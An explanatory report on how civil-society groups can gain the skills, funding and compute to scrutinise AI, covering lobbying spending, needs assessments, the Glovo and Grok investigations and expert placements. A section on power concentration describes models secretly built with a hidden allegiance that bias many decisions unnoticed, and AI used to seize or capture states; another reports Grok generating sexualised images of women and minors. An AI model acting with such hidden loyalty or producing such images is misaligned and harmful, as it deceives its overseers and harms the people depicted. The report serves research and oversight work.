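# Building civil-society capacity for AI governance: training, placements and compute grants

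## Why civil-society groups need to understand AI, and what they lack

Civil-society organisations are non-profit groups independent of government and business, such as civil-liberties associations, watchdogs, trade unions and community groups. Many now work on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, company policies and oversight that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The European AI & Society Fund pools foundations' money for such groups. Its report *Closing the expertise gap* describes the European Union's recent technology laws as based on an assumption that civil society will scrutinise products and gather the evidence needed to hold companies to account. Few groups have the staff, knowledge or computing power to do that.

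### What the groups do

Part of civil society's work is investigation. Civil-society researchers recently documented nudified images of women and children on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and gender bias in job advertising on Facebook. The European AI & Society Fund reports that regulators acted in response. Outsiders can often collect this kind of evidence without the company's help because it appears in what the product shows its users.

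Other groups contest particular uses of AI, often in court. The Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for digital-rights lawsuits in Europe, has made nearly 150 grants to 90 groups since 2018, according to Vink's *Winter 2025/2026 update on new grants* (2025). In Greece, Homo Digitalis has challenged the use of AI surveillance on citizens and at the border, with support from the European AI & Society Fund. Many of the courtroom victories of 2025 took years of continuous effort, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026).

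Civil-society groups also advise policymakers. *AI and Civil Society*, by the global civil-society alliance CIVICUS, describes how groups in Brazil successfully argued for a stronger, rights-based alternative to an AI bill that the private sector favoured. Groups inform the public too, or the people a technology affects most. FEMYSO, a European network of young Muslims, has helped its members track and call out anti-Muslim bias on social media and in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Croatian union Novi Sindikat has rallied other unions to press for employee status for gig workers on AI-driven platforms.

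Most of these accounts come from the groups' own funders and allies, who have reason to report successes. The Grok and Facebook cases are more convincing because a regulator judged the evidence good enough to act on.

### Capacity, computing power and access

Capacity is a group's lasting ability to do a kind of work. It includes people, skills, tools, money and contacts. A group that has tested an algorithm once with an outside expert's help has not gained capacity if it could not do it again.

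An individual's capacity is what they know and can do, such as a lawyer's ability to read a technical audit or a campaigner's ability to tell a tested claim about facial recognition from a sales pitch. The organisation loses those skills when the person leaves. It has capacity of its own when the work can continue after a resignation, which usually means that several people share the knowledge and managers know what to ask of them. One example is Algorithm Audit, a small Dutch organisation. In the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*, it credits a grant with letting it hire more full-time staff, run several projects at once and lead the drafting of a Dutch technical standard. The grant was core funding, which a group may spend as it sees fit. This is a grantee thanking its funder, and it does not show what would have happened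 without the money.

The third level is the field, meaning all the groups working on a subject and the links between them. The European AI & Society Fund's *About us* sets the objective of a skilled, co-ordinated and independently funded community. Coalitions can make a field look stronger than it is. *Strength in small numbers*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, looks at a wave of new coalitions on technology policy and finds very few independent organisations behind them. Most of these organisations have had to specialise in a single technology or a single tradition, such as consumer protection or competition, because no one has paid them to do more. Coalitions let them pool their resources but, as the essay points out, do not make the field any bigger.

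Some of the work also requires compute, the processing power used to train or run an AI model. Developers train a model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. A user runs the finished model by giving it a question, and gets back an answer. Training a leading model costs far more than any civil-society group could pay. Running one costs little per question, but an investigator may need many thousands of answers to show a pattern of bias.

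Model access is what an outsider may do with a model. With little access, a person can only type questions and read the replies. With more, a researcher can send questions in bulk, retrain the model on new examples or inspect its internal workings. The level of access limits what a group can find out. For example, a group may discover just by asking questions that a model treats two otherwise identical job applicants differently, but it usually has to look inside the model to explain why. Companies can also withdraw access, which is one reason to use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights. Anyone with suitable computers can download the model and run it on them, so confidential case files can stay in-house. CIVICUS reports that organisations in many countries have gone further and built their own small language models and datasets.

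### Three kinds of knowledge

A group that wants to "understand AI", such as a civil-liberties association worried about police surveillance, may want to know what AI systems can do, how AI could concentrate power, or how to use AI tools in its own work.

The association first needs to know what AI systems can do. According to a 2026 call for projects from the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, governments and businesses already collect data in bulk faster than they can analyse it, and powerful AI could sharply lower the cost of singling people out. If the association's lawyers assume that nobody examines most footage and phone records, they need to know when that stops being true. This knowledge goes out of date quickly. Longview told applicants to plan for continued progress through the decade rather than focus on what AI could do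 in mid-2026, though people disagree about which account of that progress to teach.

Knowing how AI could concentrate power is closer to constitutional law than to computer science. The association would ask questions that a good engineer may never have considered: who commands the surveillance system, which officials could refuse to operate it, whether anyone keeps logs, and which court or committee can read them.

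Skill with AI tools helps with practical work. If the police release four thousand pages of purchasing records, a small staff cannot read them all, but a language model can help sort them. A speaker at a discussion held by Forus, a global network of civil-society platforms, made the same case for using AI to analyse thousands of documents and find gaps in policy, "something no small CSO [civil-society organisation] team could do alone". Learning to use these tools does not teach the other two subjects. A campaigner may use a chatbot every day to draft letters and know nothing about how an intelligence agency would use the same model.

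### How AI could concentrate power

Here, concentration of power means a small group gaining control over others that elections, courts, markets or protest can no longer check. This goes further than the market dominance for which many European groups criticise large technology companies. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. Longview Philanthropy also includes the gradual capture of institutions, which involves much the same mechanisms.

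Anyone who wants to rule without consent has so far needed soldiers, officials, judges and intelligence officers to co-operate, and any of them can refuse, stall or leak. During South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, some military commanders refused orders, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. One way AI could make such rule easier is by taking over most of these jobs, so that a leader no longer needs these people's co-operation. The paper also argues that the slowness of large bureaucracies has limited how far leaders can impose their will.

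How much of the human check disappears would depend on how the AI systems behave. Developers could train government systems to refuse unlawful orders, a proposal called law-following AI. Longview Philanthropy wants research on it and lists difficulties, such as orders that look valid but that a court would probably strike down. It isn't clear whether the model should obey such an order or act on its own prediction of the ruling.

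A second mechanism is exclusive access. People who control the most advanced systems could keep them for themselves and use them to extend their lead. Longview says advanced models could surpass human experts in weapons research, cyber-attack, political and legal strategy, persuasion and AI development. The more useful models are for building better models, the more a short head start matters. A mild form of privileged access already exists, though it is far from a monopoly. According to Forethought, a recent US executive order gives parts of the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

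The remaining mechanism is model loyalty. A singularly loyal model puts serving one person or small group ahead of every other commitment, and obeys the law only where that helps them. The loyalty may be open, as when a head of government orders a system that answers to nobody else, or it may be secret. In Longview's example, developers build a hidden allegiance into a model that agencies and companies then adopt widely, and the model biases millions of small decisions in favour of the person or group it serves. Outsiders who can only query the model might never notice. The defences Longview suggests, such as auditable logs of training data and checks of a model's weights against an independent registry, all need deeper access.

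These are forecasts, and nobody has yet taken over a state in this way. Longview Philanthropy acknowledges that "We lack detailed forecasts of how power concentration could unfold" and that present understanding will probably turn out incomplete and partly wrong. It still considers it plausible that hard-to-reverse steps could come within five years, citing the trend in what AI agents can do unaided and the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but it gives no probability. The sources don't independently confirm one another, since Forethought published both *AI-Enabled Coups* and the policy proposals, and Longview funds work on the same problem. The premises about government are easier to check than the predicted takeover. For example, Forethought cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for targeting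 in Iran.

Civil society matters as a check largely because the alternatives are weak. A company that sells a model to a ministry often cannot see how the ministry uses it, because contracts may forbid the company to retain any data. Legislatures often lack access and expertise. Agency staff could not act as a check once AI had replaced them. Outside groups hold no government contract and need no clearance to publish. Forethought also argues that takeovers typically depend on secrecy, since too many people would resist if they knew, so an informed public offers some protection. It proposes that watchdog groups run an automated tracker of executive orders, agency directives and purchasing decisions, file systematic freedom-of-information requests, and regularly publish reports on what they find.

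That work reaches least far where the stakes may be highest, in military and intelligence agencies, which classify much of what they do and where records requests seldom succeed. Forethought acknowledges this difficulty and says its main worry about civil-society work is how much difference it will make. It also offers a hopeful precedent in the Federation of American Scientists, which contributors to the Manhattan Project founded in 1945. The federation's Nuclear Information Project now publishes what Forethought calls the gold-standard open tracker of the world's nuclear arsenals, a subject about as secret as any. The parallel is imperfect because missile silos and submarines show up in photographs, whereas a change in an agency's software may leave nothing for an outsider to see except a contract or a budget line.

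### The gap in money

The Centre for Future Generations reports that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the European Union. It compares this with the European AI & Society Fund, which it describes as Europe's largest dedicated funder of work on technology governance. The Fund put around €4 million into the field in 2025, less than 3% of the industry's annual lobbying spending.

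The €151 million comes from a study published on 29 October 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two non-profit critics of corporate lobbying. The study is based on organisations' declarations to the EU Transparency Register, a public list of lobbyists. It put the total at €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). It covers 733 digital-industry groups, according to TechCentral.ie (2025). Ten of them account for €49 million, including €10 million from Meta, the largest spender (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). The money pays for an estimated 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026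 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a lower figure of €73 million, but this does not mean that spending has halved, because it counts only the 23 technology companies and associations with the largest budgets, at least €1 million each.

The €4 million is harder to confirm. The European AI & Society Fund reports €2.4 million of new funding in 2025, less than the €3.5 million of new grants reported in its *Our impact in 2024*. Yet the number of organisations it supported rose from 45 to 60, according to its *Annual report 2025*. The €4 million probably includes payments on grants from earlier years, though this is an inference. Industry spending on lobbying is about 38 times the Fund's giving using the €4 million figure, or about 63 times using the €2.4 million figure.

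Both ratios compare unlike things. The €151 million covers lobbying on all digital law, including competition, content moderation and data protection as well as AI. It leaves out what companies spend on litigation and on lobbying national governments, whereas the Fund's grants pay for lawsuits, research and community organising as well as advocacy, in 27 countries. A like-for-like comparison isn't available because, as LobbyControl explains, organisations that register as non-commercial have had to declare their whole budget since September 2021 and can no longer declare a lobbying budget.

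The Fund is also only one source of money. The Digital Freedom Fund approved about €380,000 in June 2025 (Vink, 2025, *summer 2025 update on new grants*) and another €370,000 that November. Other foundations give directly, and unions have their members' dues. Still, if the Fund really is the largest dedicated funder, matching the industry's spending on lobbying would take some 37 more of the same size. Even if only a fifth of that spending concerned AI, that share would be about €30 million, more than seven times the Fund's higher figure.

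The register's quality is also a problem, and its errors run both ways. Registration is voluntary, and the register's managers cannot fine anyone for a false entry. Companies declare their spending in bands, and LobbyControl used the bottom of each band in the 2026 league, which lowers the total. When the two groups complained about suspect entries across all industries in 2025, the resulting corrections added €2.45 million to declared spending and removed about €45 million, partly because entire entries were deleted. Those corrections came before the October study, but they suggest treating €151 million as a declared sum with a wide margin of error, and being a little wary of the claim that it must be an underestimate.

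Access to officials is uneven too. According to Table.Media figures cited by LobbyControl, companies and business associations had 69% of meetings with European commissioners' cabinets in 2025, while NGOs had 16%, down from 22% under the previous Commission. Of the 138 people who attended five Commission workshops ahead of the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals to loosen the EU's AI and data-protection laws, 114 came from companies and nine from civil society. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU digital omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* includes an analysis that matches the proposals to industry demands. The match suggests that lobbying influenced the proposals but doesn't prove it, because Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had already singled out both laws in September 2024 and the US government was also pressing for looser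 rules.

Civil-society groups need technical expertise as well as money to work on AI. When the European AI & Society Fund invited proposals for holding people to account for harm from AI, it funded 15 of the 325 it received. About three quarters of the applicants were social-justice organisations whose main work is not technology. These groups know their own subjects, such as migration or workers' rights, but have to find technical knowledge elsewhere. The Fund says access to expertise is sometimes more valuable to them than cash. When the EU debate turned to deregulation, the Fund hired an independent legal academic to identify the provisions most worth defending, and its grantees used the analysis in talks with decision-makers.

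Civil-society groups can build lasting capacity in several ways. In a placement, a person (often a technical expert) works inside a host organisation for a fixed period, usually paid by someone else. Courses and workshops can teach existing staff what AI systems can do and how they might concentrate power. Training in AI tools is separate, and has to cover how to protect confidential material as well as how to use the software. A compute grant provides processor time, cloud credits or credits for using a company's model, and some funders and companies may add deeper access to the model itself. All of these take up staff time, which the group has to fund.

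## Finding out which skills a group needs

Before anyone pays for a course or a placement, a needs assessment identifies which skills a group has to gain. In 2025, the European AI & Society Fund and Civitates, a pooled fund that supports democracy in Europe, commissioned a study of these needs. The funders wanted to know whether groups can scrutinise the technologies they campaign on and use regulation to hold someone accountable for them. The European AI & Society Fund's brief for the study, *Strengthening technical expertise in civil society in Europe*, excludes charities' own IT systems. The funders acknowledged that nobody had clearly identified where groups need technical expertise or exactly which skills would help.

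### Working backwards from a decision

To start the assessment, the group lists the decisions it wants to influence over the next year or two and notes who will take each one, when, and under what law. A council's vote on renewing a contract for facial-recognition software is a useful entry because it has a date and known voters, while "biased policing" is too vague to plan around. Many groups have not got this far. In *How ready are social and tech justice organisations*, the European AI & Society Fund reports that only 44% of the 325 accountability proposals it had received mentioned a legal framework. Most planned softer measures, such as writing ethics frameworks or raising awareness.

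Next to each decision, the group writes down the evidence that would sway it. A data-protection authority wants recent proof that it can check for itself. A court expects an expert who can withstand questioning, while a councillor may need only a clear explanation and a few residents' experiences. Lawyers who have brought similar cases can usually say what worked, and some regulators will explain informally what they accept. The group should also ask whether it can get the material this evidence depends on. If the police won't release their test results, a statistician will have nothing to analyse, and the group first needs a lawyer who is good at freedom-of-information requests.

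The group then breaks the work on each piece of evidence into tasks and notes the skill and rough number of hours each task requires. People often leave out the hours, but these largely determine which arrangement suits the group. A skill the group needs for two weeks a year calls for a different arrangement from one it needs every day.

Finally, the group marks each skill as one it has, can borrow or must hire. It has a skill only if it can name someone, preferably two people, who have done that kind of work and have time to do it again. Borrowing is often possible. The funders' brief lists 15 organisations and projects in Europe that already use technical skills well, including AlgorithmWatch, Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International. If nobody will lend a skill the group lacks, the group has to hire someone who has it or choose a different way of influencing the decision.

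### What studies of missing skills have found

Studies of other groups can help check such a list. The one closest to the subject is *Closing the expertise gap*, which the European AI & Society Fund and Civitates published in February 2026. Its brief called for desk research and structured interviews with civil-society groups, technologists, funders, regulators and policymakers, in about 20 days of work for up to €13,500. The study concludes that too few groups have the technical skills they need. It recommends more public money, and that foundations pay for coalitions of technologists and campaigners. It also recommends that groups make more use of the help their funders already offer and change their working practices so that technologists can thrive.

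Interviews on that scale can explain why a technologist leaves a charity, but they can't show what share of charities lack one. The funders offered to find interviewees through their own networks, which probably favoured groups that already work on technology. They also started with a list of suspected barriers, including dull projects, poor career prospects and recruitment by technology companies.

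The European AI & Society Fund's analysis of the 325 proposals it received is useful because it covers what groups planned to do when applying for money. Most proposals dealt with governments' misuse of AI. Applicants seemed confident about spotting violations by public authorities but were less able to describe the effects of systems such as generative AI, or how they would challenge them. Only 7% explored how to challenge the dominance of large technology companies. Few proposals mentioned a law, and the Fund says it doesn't know whether this was because the legislation was new or because applicants lacked legal and technical expertise. The sample also includes only groups that chose to apply for AI funding, so it probably leaves out those that know least about AI.

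Other surveys are about using AI rather than scrutinising it. TechSoup, a non-profit that helps other non-profits with technology, ran an online survey in nine countries and added country reports and case studies. Groups named lack of funding, limited digital skills and too little technical support as their main barriers. Most called training their teams a top priority for the next two to three years, and groups wanted custom-built AI tools rather than generic ones. TechSoup's summary omits the number of respondents and all percentages, so it is hard to tell how reliable the ranking is. Hive Mind's *AI skills and tools tailored for civil society needs* explains that TechSoup is developing courses based on the survey, which gives it a stake in the result.

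UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026) gives firmer numbers, from a survey of 807 British charities, 71% of them small. Of those that responded, 79% routinely use AI, and 56% name limited skills as the biggest barrier to adopting it. About a third rate their boards' AI skills as poor. Six percent have researched how the people they serve use AI, a low figure for organisations that might want to speak for those people.

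In its 2026 study of the threats and obstacles that groups around the world face with AI, CIVICUS recommends money to hire technical experts, mentoring by more technical organisations, and guides and templates in as many languages as possible. These would include detailed instructions for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights. Groups outside Europe and North America may find this list more useful than the European studies, but it does not show how many groups lack each kind of help.

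Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing themselves or their own organisations, and none of these studies tested what anyone could do. People can't report lacking a skill they have never heard of, and a charity worker who says that poor skills hold back AI is probably thinking of chatbots, not auditing a police algorithm. A group can learn more about itself in an afternoon by showing its staff a supplier's claim of "99% accuracy" and asking what they would want to know before believing it. Someone with the right training will ask how many false alarms the system raises, whom the supplier tested it on and under what conditions.

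### Two investigations

In 2019 the delivery company Glovo suspended some couriers' accounts in Turin after they took part in a strike, which raised the suspicion that it was watching its workers and retaliating. A team called Tracking Exposed, which later became Reversing.Works, investigated the company over several years to find solid evidence. The team reverse-engineered the courier app of Glovo's Italian subsidiary, Foodinho, which means it took the finished program apart to work out what it does.

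AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* reports that the team found the app held a hidden rating of each courier that matched none of the scores Glovo showed them. In a test, the app sent an off-shift courier's location, phone number and email address to two companies that Glovo's privacy policy did not mention. Glovo declined to comment on the hidden score when AlgorithmWatch asked.

Technical skill was not enough at first. In 2022 the team sent an informal warning to Italy's data-protection authority, which rejected it because the data was too old. In 2023 Reversing.Works collected new evidence and wrote a technical report that the authority could quickly verify. After a year-long investigation, the authority fined Glovo €5 million in November 2024 and ordered it to correct the violations, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders*.

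The Digital Freedom Fund, which supported the case with €44,500, reports that the authority took the team's findings into account. The findings were one part of a larger case, and the authority had already fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021 for unrelated reasons, so it would be wrong to credit the team with the whole of the later fine. The grant probably covered only part of the team's work. The rejection in 2022 is the most useful detail for a needs assessment. The team already knew how to analyse an app, but it also needed to know how recent a regulator expects evidence to be.

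AI Forensics, a European non-profit, took only days to produce its first findings on Grok. Users of the social network X can tag Grok in a reply and ask it to alter someone else's photo. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes the method. On 2 January 2026, Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok in the week from 25 December, without filtering them further by content. A language model from the French company Mistral sorted the posts by what the user wanted, and at least a quarter were requests for an image.

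Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok had produced that week, and used a small, fast version of Google's Gemini to answer the same questions about each one, such as whether it showed a person, how old the person looked and whether they wore minimal clothing. The model classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing, some of them very young.

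A model can misjudge age or clothing, so its guesses need good checking. Bouchaud checked 100 images, which confirmed the shares for clothing and gender. Even if that sample was random, it could confirm a share near one half only to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to show that such images were common. The sample wasn't exhaustive, but two separate estimates support the overall picture. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate each estimated that Grok had made and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

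AI Forensics published its findings on 5 January. The timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) shows how quickly others moved:

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | French authorities open an investigation after two members of parliament raise the matter |
| 5 | AI Forensics publishes its analysis |
| 8 | The European Commission extends an order that X keep its internal documents about Grok |
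| 9 | X limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opens an investigation |
| 15 | X says it has stopped Grok from making intimate images of people |

The French investigation came before the study, so the study can't have prompted it. The later actions followed press reports and political pressure as well as the study, so the dates alone don't fully support the European AI & Society Fund's statement that civil-society research led regulators to act. The study did provide a baseline. When AI Forensics measured again on 13 and 14 January, the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%. AI Forensics could also show that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people on 20 January.

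Later that month the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (Nairametrics, 2026) lists the legal duties at stake. The investigation still had no outcome by 3 December. None of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok (Vergnolle, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ofcom has gathered its evidence and is deciding whether X complied with British law (Ofcom, *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*). A group planning this kind of work should expect the follow-up to last far longer than the research.

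The law has since given groups another decision to influence. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announces that, from 2 December 2026, the EU prohibits AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and that companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A complaint would probably need evidence much like Bouchaud's.

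The two investigations needed different skills. The Glovo team needed someone who could take apart a phone app, as well as knowledge of data-protection and labour law. For Grok, AI Forensics needed someone who could collect public posts in bulk, give a model clear questions and check its answers by hand. The second set is within reach of many more groups, particularly as AI models get better at writing the code. AI Forensics could start at once because it already had the researcher, and core grants from three foundations to pay for the work.

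### Training, hiring, hosting or sharing

Training existing staff suits skills that they will use often and that are close to what they already do. A lawyer who learns to question an accuracy figure, for example, can use that skill in every case about an algorithm. But training takes a lot of staff time. Groups that won grants in the European AI & Society Fund's first open call, in 2020, reported more expertise but said that gaining it was time-consuming, according to a summary by the fund, then called the European AI Fund. Training is also a poor way to get a rare and difficult skill. The Glovo team has given a talk on repeating its investigation, the Chaos Computer Club's *Mobile reverse engineering to empower the gig economy workers and labor unions*. It thinks activists across Europe who can already program could manage the easier parts.

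Hiring makes sense when the work would fill most of a job for several years and the group has core funding to pay for it. But recruitment is difficult. The 2020 grantees listed finding people with expertise among their challenges. In older work on data skills, *Workforce Wanted*, Zielinskie and colleagues report that private employers often offer higher pay, bigger teams and a longer record of investing in data science.

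Keeping people may be hard as well. For *Beyond Big Tech*, Chambers (2025) interviewed 23 people who used technical skills for advocacy organisations, mostly in fields with little tradition of such work. They described uncertain career paths, with no established route into or out of the job. The interviews can't show how often people quit, but a group that hires only one technologist should plan for that person leaving. It should also find someone outside the group to check the technologist's work, because colleagues without technical training are unlikely to notice mistakes in the code.

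A placed expert suits a group whose project has a clear end, or one that isn't sure it needs a permanent post. Hosting one also gives managers some practice in directing technical work before they commit to a salary. A placement is a bad fit for a case that will outlast it. Glovo's couriers waited five years between the suspensions and the fine, and an expert on a one-year placement would have left long before the regulator asked for newer data.

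Several groups can share a technical team if each needs the same rare skill for a few weeks a year. In a similar arrangement, ANEC, which represents consumers in the writing of European technical standards, is using a €118,800 grant from the European AI & Society Fund to bring in AI technologists. They comment on draft standards and advise its working group, so consumer groups that rely on ANEC don't each have to find their own expert.

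Sharing staff depends on the partners having different skills. The Fund encouraged applicants from different sectors to team up, but many partnerships in its 325 proposals were between similar organisations. If two human-rights groups without engineers pool their staff, they still have no engineer. Partners also have to agree in advance who may see confidential files and whose case comes first when two court deadlines fall in the same week.

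### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A civil-liberties organisation with 15 staff wants to stop its city's police from using live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. In nine months, the council will vote on whether to renew the contract. If it votes to renew, the group will go to court. The staff include two lawyers, a researcher and several campaigners, but nobody who can analyse data.

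| Task | Skill | Hours | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request the contract, impact assessment and test results | Freedom-of-information law | 120 | Has |
| Read and sort the documents | Research | 150 | Has |
| Interview people whom the system wrongly flagged | Interviewing, care with vulnerable people | 140 | Has |
| Prepare the legal argument | Human-rights and equality law | 250 | Has |
| Explain the findings to councillors and the press | Communication, some technical understanding | 100 | Has, with training |
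| Check the supplier's accuracy claims | Evaluation of machine-learning systems | 160 | Lacks |
| Compare error rates between ethnic groups and districts | Statistics, programming | 200 | Lacks |
| Write an expert report and answer questions in court | Recognised, independent expertise | 80 | Lacks |

The project takes 1,200 hours, of which existing staff can do 760. The other 440 amount to about 13 weeks of full-time work, so a permanent technologist would have too little to do. The 80 hours of expert testimony should go to an outside academic in any case, because a judge may doubt the independence of someone on the group's payroll.

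That leaves 360 hours. A six-month placement would provide about 900, more than twice what the group needs, and the expert could spend weeks waiting for the police to answer the records requests. The group therefore asks a shared technical team for 360 hours, starting when the documents arrive. It also trains one lawyer and the researcher for 30 hours each, so that they can brief the technical team properly and spot a weak answer. The group would make the same choice even if the work took 50% more hours than estimated.

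If the shared team has no free time before the vote, the group should host a placed expert and find useful work for the spare hours, such as teaching colleagues or examining another police system. If the police plan to buy three more AI systems over the next two years, the technical work could fill most of a job, and hiring starts to make sense. If the police refuse to release any data on errors, the group no longer needs the 200 hours of statistics and would do better to spend its money appealing against the refusal.

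## Placing technical experts in civil-society groups

A placement costs the host little cash, but the host has to find the expert useful work, supervise it and maintain the results afterwards. Most programmes call the people they place fellows, and few have placed them in rights groups. The Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellows programme is the best documented of those few. Larger programmes place scientists and engineers in government, and researchers have studied some of these more carefully.

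### The Open Web Fellows

The Ford Foundation, a large American grant-maker, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, started the programme in 2015. Mozilla's *Open Web Fellows* describes how six technologists spent ten months at six organisations: the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International, the Association for Progressive Communications, Free Press, the Open Technology Institute and Public Knowledge. All but one of the hosts were already Ford grantees. Mozilla placed eight more fellows the following year, at hosts that included Privacy International and European Digital Rights.

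Each fellow in the first year received $60,000, plus supplements for housing, relocation, health insurance and childcare. The total was about $70,500 for a fellow with no childcare costs and the smallest supplements, and $96,600 for one with the largest. Equipment, travel and visas were extra. The average later rose to $117,000 across all Mozilla fellowships that ended in 2019, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Overview of Fellowships vs Awards*.

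At the ACLU, the programmer Paola Villarreal analysed Boston police data for evidence of discrimination and built free software for presenting the data, which activists in other cities can adapt. Tim Sammut, a network security engineer, helped Amnesty test a safer way for people to send it sensitive information. Tennyson Holloway advised Public Knowledge's lawyers, researched broadband privacy and built a text-message service for following legislators' votes.

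It isn't obvious what the hosts gained from these side projects. Mozilla designed its programme mainly to develop the fellows as leaders, and lists the host's capacity as a further benefit "where applicable". A funder whose main aim is stronger organisations would want fellows to spend more of their week on the host's work.

Mozilla later paid Simply Secure, an outside organisation, to evaluate its fellowships and awards from 2016 to mid-2020. According to the Mozilla Foundation, the evaluation drew on 52 anonymous interviews and 84 survey responses. The foundation's *Host Organizations* (2021) reports that hosts gained technical capacity when their goals matched the fellow's, and that some fellows moved into public-interest work as a result. It also describes considerable confusion about what fellows were there to do. The evaluation helps identify what goes wrong, but it had no comparison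 group and does not give the share of hosts that could still do the technical work a year later.

The programme seems to have changed because Mozilla's strategy changed, and the published evidence doesn't suggest that placements had failed. Mozilla reorganised in 2017 and tried to bring its fellowships and awards under one strategy. It began funding fellows' own projects as well as placements, and later tied its funding to a plan for trustworthy AI, according to the Mozilla Foundation. It paused most of its fellowships during the evaluation described in the foundation's *Reflecting on the past, building for the future*. A host should therefore not count on a second fellow, even if the first does well.

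### Setting up a placement

A programme should choose hosts that have a specific technical task and a manager with time to supervise it. Hosts in Mozilla's programme urged it to concentrate on small organisations, where one fellow makes more difference than in a large, well-resourced group. This is plausible, but a group of five people may have nobody who can judge the fellow's work. In that case, the programme should provide a technical mentor and pay for some of the manager's time.

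The host should define the work before anyone advertises the post. Mozilla's staff, fellows and hosts often had different ideas about whether a fellow was a member of staff or a visiting collaborator. Some hosts treated fellows as ordinary employees and gave them unrelated jobs, which left little time for their projects. A one-page agreement can prevent much of this. It should state the result the host wants, who sets priorities and how many days a week the fellow works for the host. For the campaign against police facial recognition, "test the supplier's accuracy claims and teach two colleagues to repeat the test" is a better brief than "advise us on AI".

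Recruitment takes about six months. Mozilla closed applications in December 2014 and its fellows started the following June. It received 553 applications from 87 countries for six places, so a shortage of applicants is unlikely to be the main problem. TechCongress, which places technologists in the US Congress, has found that good candidates rule themselves out because they have never worked in policy. *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026) describes how the program now shows applicants the varied backgrounds of past fellows. Khan also says staff notice when applicants use AI to write large parts of their essays, which hides who the applicant is. A host would probably learn more from a short practical test followed by a conversation about the answers.

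To match fellows with hosts, Mozilla first used the hosts' lists of projects and skills to narrow the applicants to 80. The hosts chose 25 of these to interview, and each candidate spoke first with Mozilla and then with Mozilla and a host together. Mozilla made the final offers. It would be safer to let either the host or the candidate veto a match, since they have to work together for a year. Candidates also need frank information about the host. Past TechCongress fellows who had seen dysfunctional offices asked the programme's staff to be very direct when advising fellows on which office to join.

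Pay has to compete with the technology industry without causing resentment in the host's office. Some Mozilla fellows received stipends far higher than their co-workers' salaries, and some hosts gave fellows extra work because of it. According to the evaluation, Mozilla has since largely dealt with this. Neither Mozilla nor the host employed the Open Web Fellows, who had to handle their own taxes. A host that directs someone's daily work should check whether local law makes that person its employee, with rights to sick pay and holidays.

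New fellows need the most supervision at the start. One TechCongress fellow, whose colleagues had to correct mistakes, said "In the beginning I probably created more work for them." Most fellows in that programme could take on real responsibility within two months. Some of Mozilla's hosts assumed that an expert needed no guidance, and their fellows felt isolated. Once a fellow has settled in, a weekly meeting with the manager should be enough to avoid this.

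Handover should begin about three months before the placement ends. Some of Mozilla's fellows didn't know who would own and maintain their code, and a 2017 fellow never found out what effect the project had. In the programme's first year, the fellow at the Association for Progressive Communications built an interactive site from its feminist principles for the internet, but the site was still incomplete when Mozilla wrote up the programme. The host should name the colleague who will take over, and that colleague should run the tool or repeat the analysis while the fellow is still there to help. If nobody on the staff can do this, the fellow should leave something simpler.

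When a placement's funding ends, the host can hire the fellow, find a second placement or stop the work. The host needs to know before the placement begins which of these it can afford. Longer funding makes the choice easier. Alberts (2025) recalls that when California started a fellowship for its state legislature in 2009, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation brought together several funders and gave a five-year matching grant of $3.5 million. The programme could plan beyond its first group of fellows and did not depend on one foundation.

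### Current programmes, and advocates in technical organisations

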